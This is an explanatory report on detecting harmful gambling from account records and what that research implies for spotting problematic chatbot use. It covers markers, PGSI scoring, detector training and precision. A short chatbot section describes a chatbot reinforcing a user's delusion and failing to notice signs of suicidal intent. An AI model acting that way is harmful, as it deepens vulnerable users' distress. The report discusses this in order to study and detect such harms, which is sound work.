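# Detecting Problematic Chatbot Use: What Research on Gambling Harm Shows

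## Background: gambling harm, chatbot harm and the records companies keep

Online gambling companies analyse their customers' account records to find people whose gambling is harming them. If the records suggest harm, a company may message or phone the customer, suggest a spending limit, or close the account. Several regulators now require such systems. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, count at least 40 academic studies on detecting harmful gambling and cite a review that found 11 commercial detection systems. Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, keep records that are similar in some ways. They have also begun to look for users in trouble, but research on how well they do this is much newer.

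### How an online gambling account works

A customer opens an account with an operator, a company licensed to offer gambling, and pays in money, called a deposit. The customer then bets from the account balance, and the amount risked on a single bet is the stake. Winnings go back into the balance, and a withdrawal moves money from the balance to the customer's bank. A session is one continuous stretch of play.

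The amounts a gambler deposits, stakes and loses can differ a lot. Suppose a customer deposits £50, plays 400 spins of an online slot machine at £1 each, and wins £370. The customer has staked £400, lost £30 and still has £20 to withdraw. If a survey later asks how much the customer spent, £50, £400 and £30 are all honest answers. Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023) raise this problem with gambling surveys in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, and add that people's estimates of their losses can be less than half the true figure.

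The operator's software logs every step of a customer's gambling. It has to, because the balance is money that the company owes the customer, and each bet changes it. GLI's *Gaming Information Security GIS Common Controls Audit* (2024), a standard from a firm that tests gambling equipment, lists wagers, payouts, deposits and withdrawals among the transactions that a gambling system processes. Operators also have legal reasons to keep records. Under the Gambling Commission's *RTS 1 customer account information*, a technical rule from Britain's gambling regulator, customers must be able to see at least three months of their account and gambling history without contacting the operator.

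Telemetry is the data that a service automatically records about its own use. In gambling it usually includes some sign-up details, the number and timing of deposits, and the amounts staked, won and lost, which analysts can total by bet, session or day. Physical casinos never had such complete records. Early detection work there relied on loyalty cards, as Ghaharian and colleagues note, and play without a card wasn't recorded. Online records are also incomplete, because each covers only one platform. A person who spreads heavy gambling over four operators may look like a moderate customer to each of them.

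### Problem gambling and how surveys measure it

Problem gambling is a common term for gambling that causes several kinds of trouble at once, in a person's family life, finances or work. Gambling disorder is the medical diagnosis, listed in both of the main classifications of mental disorders. It requires a persistent pattern of gambling despite significant distress or impairment. Gambling harm is the broadest term and covers any damage that gambling does to finances, health, relationships or work, including damage to people who do not gamble, such as a spouse who discovers the debts.

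Most large surveys measure problem gambling with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions about the past 12 months. Carepatron's *Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI)*, a template for clinicians, gives the first question as "Have you bet more than you could really afford to lose?" Other questions ask whether the person has gone back on a later day to try to win back lost money, which gamblers and researchers call chasing, and whether they have borrowed money or sold things to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so totals range from 0 to 27.

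A total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. Someone can reach 8 by answering "sometimes" to eight of the nine questions. The table shows the score bands and the share of adults in each, according to the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* for 2025.

| PGSI score | Category | Share of all adults | Share of adults who gambled in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Low risk | 7.8% | 13.2% |
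| 3 to 7 | Moderate risk | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 8 or more | Problem gambling | 2.4% | 4.0% |

About 1.3 million people in Great Britain are in the top band, with scores of 8 or more. Among gamblers, 10.4% of those aged 18 to 24 scored that high, compared with 0.8% of those aged 75 and over.

The best worldwide estimate comes from *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (Tran, Wardle and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 366 survey samples and estimated that 1.41% of adults, or roughly 72 million people, have a gambling problem. The rate varies widely by product. It was 15.8% among adults who had played online casino games or slots in the past year, with a margin of error from 10.7% to 21.6%, and 2.0% among buyers of lottery and raffle tickets. Online slots may not cause all of this difference, since people who already gamble too much may seek them out and may also gamble on many other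 products. Whatever the cause, an online casino should expect roughly one in six of its customers to have a serious problem, and a lottery roughly one in fifty.

These estimates all depend on how people are asked. SBC News (2026) reported that the Health Survey for England found problem gambling in 1% of adults in 2024, while the preceding round of the Gambling Commission's survey found 2.7% in Great Britain, also using the PGSI. The Gambling Commission attributes much of the gap between such surveys to interviewers, because people admit to less when someone asks them in person. The PGSI's designers also did not intend it as a clinical tool, and GambleAware (2023), a British charity, notes a continuing debate over how to use it to measure harm. This uncertainty also affects detection, because researchers often check a detector by comparing its flags with customers' PGSI scores.

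The PGSI also omits many harms, so the British survey asks separately about severe consequences, such as violence, crime, the breakdown of a relationship or the loss of something valuable. Of adults who had gambled in the past year, 2.7% reported at least one. Less severe harms were more common; 6.4% had cut back on everyday spending at least occasionally, and 5.9% had lied to their family. Among people with someone close to them who gambles, 4.8% had themselves suffered a severe consequence of that person's gambling.

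In the same survey, 47.3% of people who scored 8 or more had sought some kind of support for their gambling in the past year, so slightly more than half had not. Operators offer tools that customers can choose to use, such as deposit limits, which cap what a customer can pay in over a given period, and self-exclusion, where a customer asks the operator to bar them from gambling for a set time. But few customers use such tools, according to Ghaharian and colleagues, and researchers disagree about whether the ones who do are the ones who most need them. An operator that waits for customers to come forward will miss many of those in difficulty, which is a reason to want automatic detection.

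### From records to behavioural markers

In medicine, a biomarker is an objective measurement that indicates a disease process. High blood sugar, for example, points to diabetes, often before the patient has noticed anything wrong. Similarly, a behavioural marker here is a pattern in a person's recorded use of a product that is statistically associated with harm, such as a customer making five deposits in one evening. Researchers have proposed dozens of these markers, which Ghaharian and colleagues sort into five families: betting, payments, the timing and breadth of play, the use of tools such as deposit limits, and profile details such as age.

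Behavioural markers are harder to interpret than the medical markers they are compared to. High blood sugar has a known connection to diabetes, and a laboratory can repeat the test. A behavioural marker is usually a correlation whose meaning depends on facts outside the record. Losing £500 in a month can be minor for one customer and leave another unable to pay the rent, and the operator generally cannot tell which is the case. Long hours of play may be a harmless hobby, or a way of coping with distress that is causing the person to lose a job. Two customers with identical records can be in very different situations, and more computation cannot tell them apart if the operator never recorded the difference.

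### What chatbot services record, and the harms at issue

A chatbot account holds some of the same material. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists account and payment details, the dates and times of access, the features a person uses, and the general area the device connects from. It also lists everything the user types and any files, images and audio they upload. Conversations stay on the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them within 30 days unless it has a safety, legal or similar reason to keep them, or has already de-identified them for training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appear to train their models on users' chats by default, and that some keep the chats indefinitely. At least one service, Character.AI, where users talk to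 invented characters, also records time spent. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that parents can get reports on their child's activity and hours there.

Compulsive use is the chatbot harm that most resembles problem gambling. The person wants to cut down and fails, or carries on while sleep, study or relationships suffer. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about such experiences. They found people hooked on role-play, a simulated companion, or an endless chain of questions and answers. Because these people already described themselves as hooked, their posts show that the complaint exists but not how common it is. Chatbot addiction is not a formally recognised medical condition, and some researchers prefer the term "problematic use", according to Claims Journal's *If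 AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026). In this report, problematic chatbot use means use that a person struggles to control or that damages their health, relationships, work or grip on reality.

Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot for emotional support at the expense of other people or obligations. It need not involve many hours of use. A chatbot may also reinforce a delusion, for instance by agreeing with a frightened user who believes that aircraft are following them. In a missed crisis, a user gives signs of suicidal intent and the service fails to respond properly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a service can miss these signs when they are scattered across separate conversations that each look harmless alone. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026)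 refers to several deaths that followed sustained chatbot use, and to wrongful-death lawsuits over such cases.

Gambling detection has no close counterpart to a chatbot's failure to notice that a user is in crisis. Gambling operators look for harm caused by their own product, but a person in despair may bring a chatbot a problem that began elsewhere. The chatbot company then has to decide how far it is responsible for noticing.

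OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Comparing them with the 1.41% for problem gambling would be misleading, because the gambling figure is based on survey answers about a whole year, while OpenAI's figures count what the company's own methods detected in a week. OpenAI also warned that its figures might change materially as those methods improved.

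### The parts of a detection system

In March 2025 the Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million. Ghaharian and colleagues report that one of the firm's faults was failing to identify a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days as possibly at risk. The bets were presumably on record, since the regulator could add them up. The process could have failed at several points between recording the bets and responding to them.

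A detection system starts from signals, the behavioural markers that a company computes from its telemetry. It also needs a measurable definition of the harm that the signals should predict, such as a PGSI score or a customer's later self-exclusion. A model then combines the signals, from fewer than 10 markers to more than 100, into a score for each person. The company acts when that score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more people in difficulty but also bothers more people who are fine. The response can range from an automatic message to closing the account. The interests of whoever runs the system matter too, because a gambling operator chooses its own threshold, pays for its own phone calls to customers, and makes its money from the losses of the customers it might have to call.

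British licence conditions require gambling operators to "identify, act and evaluate", in the Gambling Commission's words. Evaluation is easy to neglect, but an operator can flag the right customers and still not help them if its messages have no effect.

### Why compare the two, and two plain limits

Chatbot use invites comparison with gambling because companies in both industries deal with people through personal accounts, log the time of each action, and can step in while the person is still using the product. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, a measure gambling sites have used for years. CTV News' *AI chatbot addiction a rising worry among researchers*, reporting on work at the University of British Columbia, likened the symptoms heavy chatbot users describe to those of gambling addiction, especially the way the activity takes over a person's thoughts.

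The first difference between gambling harm and chatbot harm is financial. A gambler's losses are a harm in themselves, and the operator's records measure them exactly, though they don't show what the customer could afford. Chatbot companies have no equivalent measure, because most users pay nothing or a flat subscription and can pay the same in a disastrous month as in an ordinary one. Four of the first six questions in the PGSI are about money, and it is not obvious how to adapt them for someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning. Companies can still count hours and messages, but both counts can be high for a programmer at work as well as for a person experiencing a delusion.

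The second limit concerns what people say. A betting record shows that a customer deposited five times in an evening, but not why. A chat log may contain the reason in the user's own words, such as a job loss or a sleepless week, which a gambling operator could never see. That could make detection far better than anything in gambling. It also makes detection more intrusive. King and colleagues point out that a conversation can disclose much more about a person than a form or a search query. Words are also harder to interpret than sums of money, because a novelist's draft, a dark joke and a real plan for suicide may share most of their vocabulary.

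## Which gambling patterns are treated as signs of harm

Operators know little about what their customers think or feel, so they build nearly all their markers from amounts and times. Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff (2025), in *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response*, reviewed 68 studies of gambling records and sorted the markers into 65 categories, which make up the five families named earlier. They gave each marker an evidence score from 0 to 10, where 5 is average. A marker scores higher if more studies have used it and those studies had better methods, but the score does not measure how well the marker identifies people in trouble.

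| Family | Categories | Examples | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 18 | Number and size of deposits, declined deposits, cancelled withdrawals | 5.5 |
| Play | 16 | Amount staked, net loss, number of bets | 5.3 |
| Engagement | 14 | Days played, session length, time of day, range of products | 5.1 |
| Profile | 13 | Age, gender, location | 5.0 |
| Safety tools | 4 | Setting a deposit limit, taking a break | 4.2 |

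### Money staked, lost and deposited

Play markers come from the log of bets and include the total staked, the net loss and the speed of play, measured as the time between bets. Heavy losses can do damage directly, and fast betting leaves little time to reconsider. Some researchers prefer the theoretical loss, which removes the effect of luck by multiplying the amount staked by the house edge, the operator's average share of each stake. A customer who stakes £1,000 on a slot machine with a 4% edge has a theoretical loss of £40, even if they finish £200 ahead. But critics cited by Delfabbro and colleagues point out that sports bets may have no fixed edge, and that a bad blackjack player loses more than the edge implies.

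Most customers lose little. In the Netherlands Gambling Authority's *Markers of Risk*, which covers 25 operators from October 2023 to September 2024, the median account lost €35 a month. The average was €137 because a few accounts lost far more. People with small losses can also have gambling problems. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) cites a survey of online poker players in which the risk factors for problem gambling included losing more than €45 in 30 days and depositing at least three times in 12 hours.

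Operators base payment markers on the time, amount and method of each deposit, and whether it went through. Someone who sets a budget for the evening and keeps to it needs only one deposit, so several in one evening suggest that the person has exceeded their budget or never set one. Averages can hide such evenings, so the Dutch regulator looks at each account's busiest day of the month. Among accounts not held by occasional players, the median was two deposits on that day, and 7% had ten or more.

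A declined deposit is an attempted payment that never reaches the gambling account. If the bank refused it because the customer had run out of money, it is one of the more direct signs of financial trouble that an operator can see. But a payment can also fail because of suspected fraud, so the marker is more useful when the operator records the reason. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026), a study of Swedish slot players, combines deposits denied by the operator and deposits cancelled by the player over the previous seven days into one count. Sweden had a temporary cap on deposits at the time, so some of the denials may reflect the cap rather than a lack of money.

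A customer cancels a withdrawal by asking to move money to the bank and then reversing the request before it takes effect, which makes the money available for gambling again. This may mean that the customer intended to stop and couldn't. Cancelled withdrawals are often too rare to help a detector much, according to Delfabbro and colleagues. Great Britain also prohibits operators from letting customers cancel withdrawals, as Ghaharian and colleagues note in their paper on benchmarks, so the pattern cannot appear in British records.

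### Time, products, safety tools and profile

Engagement markers describe when, how often and how widely a person gambles. Many of them depend on how the analyst defines a session, because an online casino has no closing time to mark the end of one. Auer and Griffiths count a session as over after 15 minutes without a bet, while the European standard EN 18144, described below, uses 5 minutes. A customer who stops for ten minutes and then resumes betting has played one session under the first rule and two under the second. The definition affects every marker calculated per session, such as average session length or number of deposits.

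Definitions of night play also differ. The Swedish study uses the share of playing time in sessions that start between 23:00 and 05:59 Universal Time (one or two hours later in Swedish time). The Dutch regulator defines night as midnight to six and counts anyone who plays on five or more nights in a month or loses more than €300 at night. People who play at night may be hiding their gambling from their family or unable to stop, but they may also work late shifts. Delfabbro and colleagues consider the marker generally well supported, but its evidence score in the Ghaharian review is only 4.7, partly because the 16 studies that used it had weaker methods than most. The Dutch regulator says night-time sports betting may be a stronger sign than night-time casino play because it is more unusual.

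Breadth of involvement, the number of different products a person uses, has an evidence score of 6.0. Higher-risk gamblers tend to use more products. They also favour fast, continuous ones such as slots and in-play betting (betting on a match while it is under way).

Operators can track the use of safety tools by counting how often a customer sets, raises, lowers or removes a limit. Repeated increases suggest that the person tried to control their spending and gave up. A single increase might only reflect a pay rise, and a first limit could reflect either good planning or growing worry. Many studies try to predict self-exclusion, but few have tested whether earlier use of limits and breaks is a warning sign.

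Profile markers are mostly fixed facts about the customer. Age has a high evidence score of 6.3, but it doesn't show what a particular person is doing, and a detector that uses it may rate two customers differently for identical play. The link between age and risk also varies between datasets. Among the casino players whom Auer and Griffiths studied, the average age of the low-, medium- and high-risk groups differed by less than a year.

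### Level, change and variability

An analyst can calculate the size of any of these quantities, whether it is growing, and how much it fluctuates. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each stake £400 over four weeks. Ann stakes £100 every week. Ben's stakes grow, from £40 to £80, £120 and then £160. Cara's fluctuate, at £180, £20, £20 and £180.

A level marker, such as the monthly total, is the same for all three. A change marker distinguishes Ben, whose stakes rise by £40 a week, while a straight line fitted to Ann's or Cara's stakes shows no rise. A variability marker, such as the standard deviation, distinguishes Cara. The standard deviation measures how far the weekly figures typically lie from their average, and is £80 for Cara, about £45 for Ben and zero for Ann.

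Change markers need a baseline from the person's own past. *Two-resolution state modelling* uses each player's first 28 active days, or all of them if there are fewer, to find the median of each measure and the typical distance from it. Each day's score is the number of typical distances between that day's value and the median. If a player stakes a median of £20 a day and the typical distance is £5, a day with £40 in stakes scores 4. The study averages these scores over several measures, including turnover, playing time and night play, and classes an average of 1 or more as high.

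The weakness of this method is that some people are already in trouble during the baseline period. Deng, Lesch and Clark (2019) raise this problem in *Applying Data Science to Behavioural Analysis of Online Gambling*. A customer who loses a ruinous amount every month from the day they join shows no escalation. Level markers can detect that customer, but they miss someone on a low income whose spending has tripled from a small amount.

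Some evidence supports treating both change and variability in betting as signs of harm. Deng and colleagues describe research finding that, among customers of the European betting site bwin, rising bet sizes during the first month predicted later account closure. Other analyses of the same site found that widely varying bet sizes were a useful marker of risk. One group of researchers found that higher-risk gamblers more often showed a "sawtooth" pattern, in which bets build up over several days and then collapse as the money runs out.

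### Measuring loss chasing

Like the PGSI, the DSM-5 (the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual) describes chasing as returning another day to win back lost money. At an online casino, people can also chase a loss within seconds, so Auer and Griffiths compared five ways to measure chasing, using one month of records from 16,771 online casino players in Britain, Spain and Sweden. This invented account history shows how the measures work.

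| Session | Deposits | Total staked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 20:00 | 1 | £40 | +£10 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | 1 | £60 | −£40 |
| Tuesday 22:00 | 3 | £120 | +£20 |
| Wednesday 21:00 | 0 | £15 | −£5 |
| Thursday 20:00 | 0 | £80 | −£80 |

**Within a session**, the measure is a rank correlation between the order of the bets and their size. It is +1 if every bet is larger than the one before and −1 if every bet is smaller. If the customer bet £5, £10, £15, £20, £30 and £40 on Tuesday night, the correlation is +1. But the calculation ignores whether the bets won or lost, so a customer who raised their stakes during a winning streak would get the same score.

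**Across sessions**, the analyst compares each session's result with the amount staked in the next session, if that follows within 24 hours. Here the customer staked £120 after the £40 loss, £80 after the £5 loss, £60 after the £10 win and £15 after the £20 win. The next stake was always larger after a worse result, so the correlation is −1, the strongest possible sign of chasing.

**Across days**, the analyst adds Tuesday's sessions together, for a total of £180 staked and a £20 loss. Monday's £10 win comes before the largest daily stake, £180, Wednesday's £5 loss comes before £80, and Tuesday's £20 loss comes before £15. The correlation is +1, the opposite of chasing. The daily totals don't show that the customer tried on Tuesday night to win back that afternoon's loss.

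The other two measures are the share of sessions that end with less than €5 in the account and the share with more than one deposit. This customer made more than one deposit in one in five sessions, or 20%.

In the real data, only repeat deposits clearly separated the risk groups. Low-risk players made more than one deposit in 5% of their sessions, medium-risk players in 13% and high-risk players in 18%. All three correlations were close to zero in every group. Low-risk players emptied their accounts slightly more often than high-risk players.

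The result for repeat deposits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the risk groups came from a commercial tool that Auer developed rather than from a survey or a diagnosis. The tool's risk score already includes the amount of money spent and the number of failed deposits. Someone who deposits several times in a session would tend to score high whether or not they were chasing losses.

Researchers can also measure how soon a person returns after losing. This measure is closer to the diagnostic wording, a connection that *Does Losing on a Previous Betting Day Predict How Long it Takes* makes in a study of horse-race betting. *Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino* (Zhang, Rights and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.9 million sessions by 15,544 people in British Columbia and found that, overall, gamblers returned more slowly after a losing session and more quickly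 after a winning one.

The timescale may explain part of this. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which people bet less in the week after a loss but more as their total losses built up over months. They also warn that averages can hide a minority who respond to losses in the opposite way from the rest, and these may be the people it is most important to detect.

### Matching accounts to the diagnostic criteria

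Chasing is one of nine DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four criteria; four or five count as mild, and eight or nine as severe. Catania and Griffiths looked for equivalents of the criteria in the account records of 982 British customers of one operator. They then used cluster analysis, which groups similar records, to sort the customers.

Their measure of chasing compared a customer's largest deposit in three months with the first deposit after registering. Someone who started with £10 and later deposited £200 would have a ratio of 20. Auer and Griffiths object that this ratio cannot detect chasing within a session and does not match the DSM-5 definition. A cautious newcomer who tried the site with £10 before depositing their usual amount would also have a high ratio. Cluster analysis alone also cannot establish which customers a clinician would diagnose.

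The table lists the nine criteria in brief, with the closest thing to each that an ordinary account might contain.

| Criterion | Possible trace in an account |
|---|---|
| Needs to bet more to get the same excitement | Rising stakes |
| Is restless or irritable when cutting down | None |
| Has repeatedly failed to cut back or stop | Limits set and then raised; a return after self-exclusion |
| Is often preoccupied with gambling | Frequent logins |
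| Gambles when distressed | None |
| Chases losses | Repeat deposits; larger stakes after losses |
| Lies about gambling | None |
| Has put a relationship, job or education at risk | None |
| Relies on others for money | Rarely any; perhaps a payment card in another name |

Someone could qualify for a diagnosis by meeting the four criteria marked "None", even though none of them would show in the betting record. The other traces are indirect; rising stakes, for instance, don't measure excitement. A customer might mention distress or a failing marriage in an email to customer service, and Deng and colleagues cite research that used the text of such emails to identify people who later excluded themselves. However, most of the markers in the 68 studies come from transactions.

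### The European standard and the regulators' lists

The European Committee for Standardization approved EN 18144, *Online gambling*, on 26 October 2025. It is a voluntary standard that sets out nine markers as a minimum:

- volume of stakes
- speed of play
- depositing behaviour
- cancelled withdrawals
- contact that the player starts
- gambling time
- gambling products
- use of safety tools
- losses

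Operators that follow the standard must examine the level of each marker and any change from the player's usual pattern, and they must consider the markers together. An operator that writes its own rules should use a points system or something similar. One that uses machine learning must give the model all nine markers, though the model may give some of them no weight.

The committee considered adding chasing as a separate marker but decided against it. Its 2024 draft, *Online Gambling*, explains that chasing had no agreed definition and that combinations of the other markers would presumably reveal it anyway. The lack of agreement is not surprising, given how much the result depends on the timescale.

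EN 18144 sets no thresholds and gives no guidance on what to do about a customer who seems at risk. It warns that any threshold will flag some customers who are not at risk, such as wealthy people who bet large sums. One operator could flag 1% of its customers and another 10%, and both would comply, even if neither contacted the customers it flagged. EN 18144 also states that following it does not ensure a good policy.

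Britain's Gambling Commission has a similar but looser list, which Ghaharian and colleagues summarise as customer spend, patterns of spend, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, contact from the customer, use of gambling management tools, and account indicators. "Account indicators" could cover almost anything about payments. Both this list and EN 18144 include contact from customers, which only one of the 68 studies had examined. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest that industry practice may be ahead of research, or that researchers cannot get the data.

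The Dutch regulator sorts its markers into five groups: intensity, loss of control, increase in gambling, operator behaviour, and features of the games. It puts repeated deposits, night play and repeated increases in limits under loss of control. Operator behaviour is the unusual group, with measures such as how much a customer loses before the operator first steps in. The regulator included it to compare companies rather than to flag individual players. It also prefers the term "markers of risk" because it considers it too late once harm has occurred. Unlike the European standard, it gives a figure, counting net deposits above €700 a month, or €300 for customers under 24, as a sign of risky behaviour.

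### What the markers miss

Operators usually do not know what a customer earns. The Netherlands Gambling Authority draws on research that separates high rollers, who gamble large sums, from overspenders, who exceed limited budgets. Overspenders are typically not among the biggest losers. They play less often but for high stakes, often when they are short of money, such as in the days before payday. An operator that ranks customers by losses will reach the high rollers first and may never get to the overspenders. Britain has introduced financial checks on customers whose net losses reach £150 in any 30 days, which could partly fill this gap.

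Information about life circumstances is harder to obtain. Operators could check official records for bankruptcies and court judgments for unpaid debt, but they are unlikely to see any sign of a bereavement or a divorce.

Operators also cannot see accounts held elsewhere, and such accounts are common. The Dutch regulator estimates that half of players use more than one account within six months, and these must be with different operators because Dutch customers can hold only one account with each. In Britain, a scheme called GamProtect lets operators warn each other about customers at risk, but an expert interviewed by Ghaharian and colleagues said it covered only a small part of the industry in 2025.

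## Training a detector and measuring its errors

Researchers have tried many ways of combining these markers into a single score. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) reviewed 31 academic studies that used statistical models to try to identify or predict harmful gambling. Most used supervised machine learning or ordinary regression. Both methods use data on past customers with known outcomes to calculate how much weight to give each marker.

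### From account records to a score

To find out which customers would score 8 or more on the PGSI, an operator's analyst first condenses each customer's log into one row of a table. Thousands of bets over 30 days might become 34 deposits, 16 days of play and an average session of 33 minutes. This step, called aggregation, loses detail. Marionneau and colleagues report that all 31 studies did it, typically producing totals for periods of one to twelve months. A model trained on monthly totals cannot respond to a disastrous evening while it is happening.

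The analyst then labels each row 1 if the customer is known to have a problem and 0 if not. The records should stop before the date of the label. If they continued past a self-exclusion, the model could identify it from the sudden absence of bets, which would not help to predict it.

The next step is to train the detector. The simplest common method is logistic regression, which multiplies each marker by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The program adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

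A random forest instead combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer makes more than two deposits a day and, if so, whether the average session lasts over half an hour. Each path through the questions ends in a prediction. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so the program builds several hundred, each from a different random sample of the customers, and chooses each question from only a few randomly selected markers. The trees then make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when their predictions are combined. If 210 of 300 trees predict a problem, the customer's score is 0.7. Forests can also detect combinations that a weighted sum misses, such as when night play predicts a problem only among people who also deposit repeatedly.

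The last step is to test the model on people whose data was not used to train it. In *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2026) trained their models on 80% of their sample and tested them on the other 20%. Otherwise, a model could score very well by fitting patterns found only in the training group.

### What the label leaves out

A model can only learn to find the people whom its label marks as cases. Five of the 31 studies used self-exclusion, which is convenient because the operator already has it on file. But PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), a British project commissioned by GambleAware, found that 80% of problem gamblers had never self-excluded, and that only 31% of people who had self-excluded were problem gamblers. If self-exclusion were itself a detector, it would have a sensitivity of 20% and a precision of 31%.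 (The second figure may be a little harsh, since some people who excluded themselves in the past could have recovered by the time of the survey.)

Many self-excluders have barely gambled on the site they exclude themselves from. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, cite a study by Catania and Griffiths of customers who had chosen a six-month exclusion. About half did so within a week of opening the account, and a fifth within a day. Some may have only wanted to close an account they did not need, while others may have had a serious problem that developed on another site. Either way, their records contain almost no play for a detector to learn from. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest training only on self-excluders with a long enough history of play. That removes the newcomers, but problem gamblers who never exclude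 themselves are still labeled 0, so the detector is trained to treat their play as harmless.

Account closure has similar faults, though it helps if the operator records a reason. In the data that the betting site bwin released to researchers, some closed accounts list "gambling problems" as the reason. This is more specific than self-exclusion alone, but it covers only customers who recognised their problem and told the company. The data are also old and come from one operator.

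Twelve studies used survey answers, mostly from the PGSI. These answers can identify people who have never asked for help, and Ghaharian and colleagues consider them more reliable than self-exclusion. But it is hard to get honest answers from a representative group. PwC's survey went to more than 160,000 customers and 6.5% replied. In Auer and Griffiths's 2022 study, players found the PGSI themselves in the casino's "Responsible Gaming" section, where people already worried about their gambling are more likely to look. Some respondents also rush. In their 2026 study, Auer and Griffiths discarded about a quarter of 2,130 respondents for answering all nine questions in under a minute. If the operator asks the questions, customers may also understate their problems for fear of losing their account.

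Survey labels also cover more gambling than one site's records do. The PGSI covers all of a person's gambling, and PwC found that 76% of problem gamblers used more than one gambling site, compared with 52% of people who scored 0. A problem gambler who loses £2,000 a month on one site and £20 on another is labelled 1 at both, but no algorithm could detect the problem from the second site's records.

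### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and AUC

Sensitivity, also called recall or the hit rate, is the share of people with the problem whom a detector flags. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the problem, which is what an employee about to phone a flagged customer would want to know.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all customers who have the problem. For example, a detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% would have a precision of about 40% among customers of an online casino, where about 16% have a gambling problem, but only about 7% among lottery customers, of whom about 2% do.

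| | Casino (16%) | Lottery (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a problem | 1,600 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,120 | 140 |
| Missed | 480 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,680 | 1,960 |
| Precision | 40% | 6.7% |

The general formula, with every quantity written as a fraction, is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

At the lottery, 14 of every 15 flagged customers do not have a gambling problem. The detector works as well there as at the casino, but the lottery has far more healthy customers for each one with a problem, so more of the flags are false. The detector would need a specificity of about 98% to reach 40% precision at the lottery with the same sensitivity. Still, a flagged lottery customer is more than three times as likely to have a problem as a randomly chosen one. That may justify sending an automatic message,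 but it hardly justifies closing the account.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the operator sets the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the problem scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would give 0.5 on average. Suppose two problem gamblers score 0.8 and 0.4, and three other customers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The problem gambler scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a problem gambler with another customer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

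Because the AUC compares people in pairs, the base rate does not affect it. If there were 3,000 other customers instead of three, with the same mix of scores, the AUC would still be 0.83, but at a threshold of 0.5 the system would wrongly flag 1,000 people to find one problem gambler. Marionneau and colleagues make the same point with a sample of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a problem. A model with an AUC of 0.9 might catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 100 others, so its precision would be 8%. Most of the studies they reviewed relied on the AUC, even though the share of problem gamblers in their samples ranged from less than 1% to 20%. Only three studies used the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision falls as a detector catches more of the problem gamblers.

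### How well the models perform

PwC surveyed customers of Bet365, Ladbrokes, Sky Betting & Gaming and William Hill in 2016 and linked 10,635 replies to two years of account data. A model using only demographic details, such as age and employment, had an AUC of 0.751. Adding ten behavioural markers, calculated over 12 months, raised the AUC to 0.905. When PwC flagged the 20% of people with the highest scores, sensitivity was 73% and precision was 53.5%.

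These figures come from an easier task than the one operators face. PwC compared the 675 people who scored 8 or more on the PGSI with the 3,947 who scored 0, and left out the 6,013 in between. The model wrongly flagged about 11% of the people who scored 0. PwC reports that the middle groups had higher risk scores than the people who scored 0, so the same threshold would have flagged at least 11% of them too. Including them would reduce precision to about 31% at most. Some of the extra flags would still be useful, since a person who scores 7 may well benefit from a message. But a model that separates the two ends of the scale may not place people in the middle accurately.

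In a French study summarised by Auer and Griffiths, Perrot and colleagues tried to predict all four levels of risk. Among people who played poker or bet on sports and horses, their model correctly classified 85% of problem gamblers and 84% of people without problems. It correctly classified only 24% of the low-risk group and 12% of the moderate-risk group, the two groups an operator would most want to reach early.

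Researchers in Quebec linked the PGSI answers of 9,145 customers of the province's public gambling site to their account records from the preceding 12 months. They calculated 144 predictors and compared six methods. Random forests did best, with an AUC of 0.84 for scores of 5 or more and 0.83 for scores of 8 or more. However, customers needed only one bet that year to qualify for the study. Auer and Griffiths suspect that this inflated the AUCs, because many participants had hardly gambled recently and such people are easy to distinguish from active gamblers.

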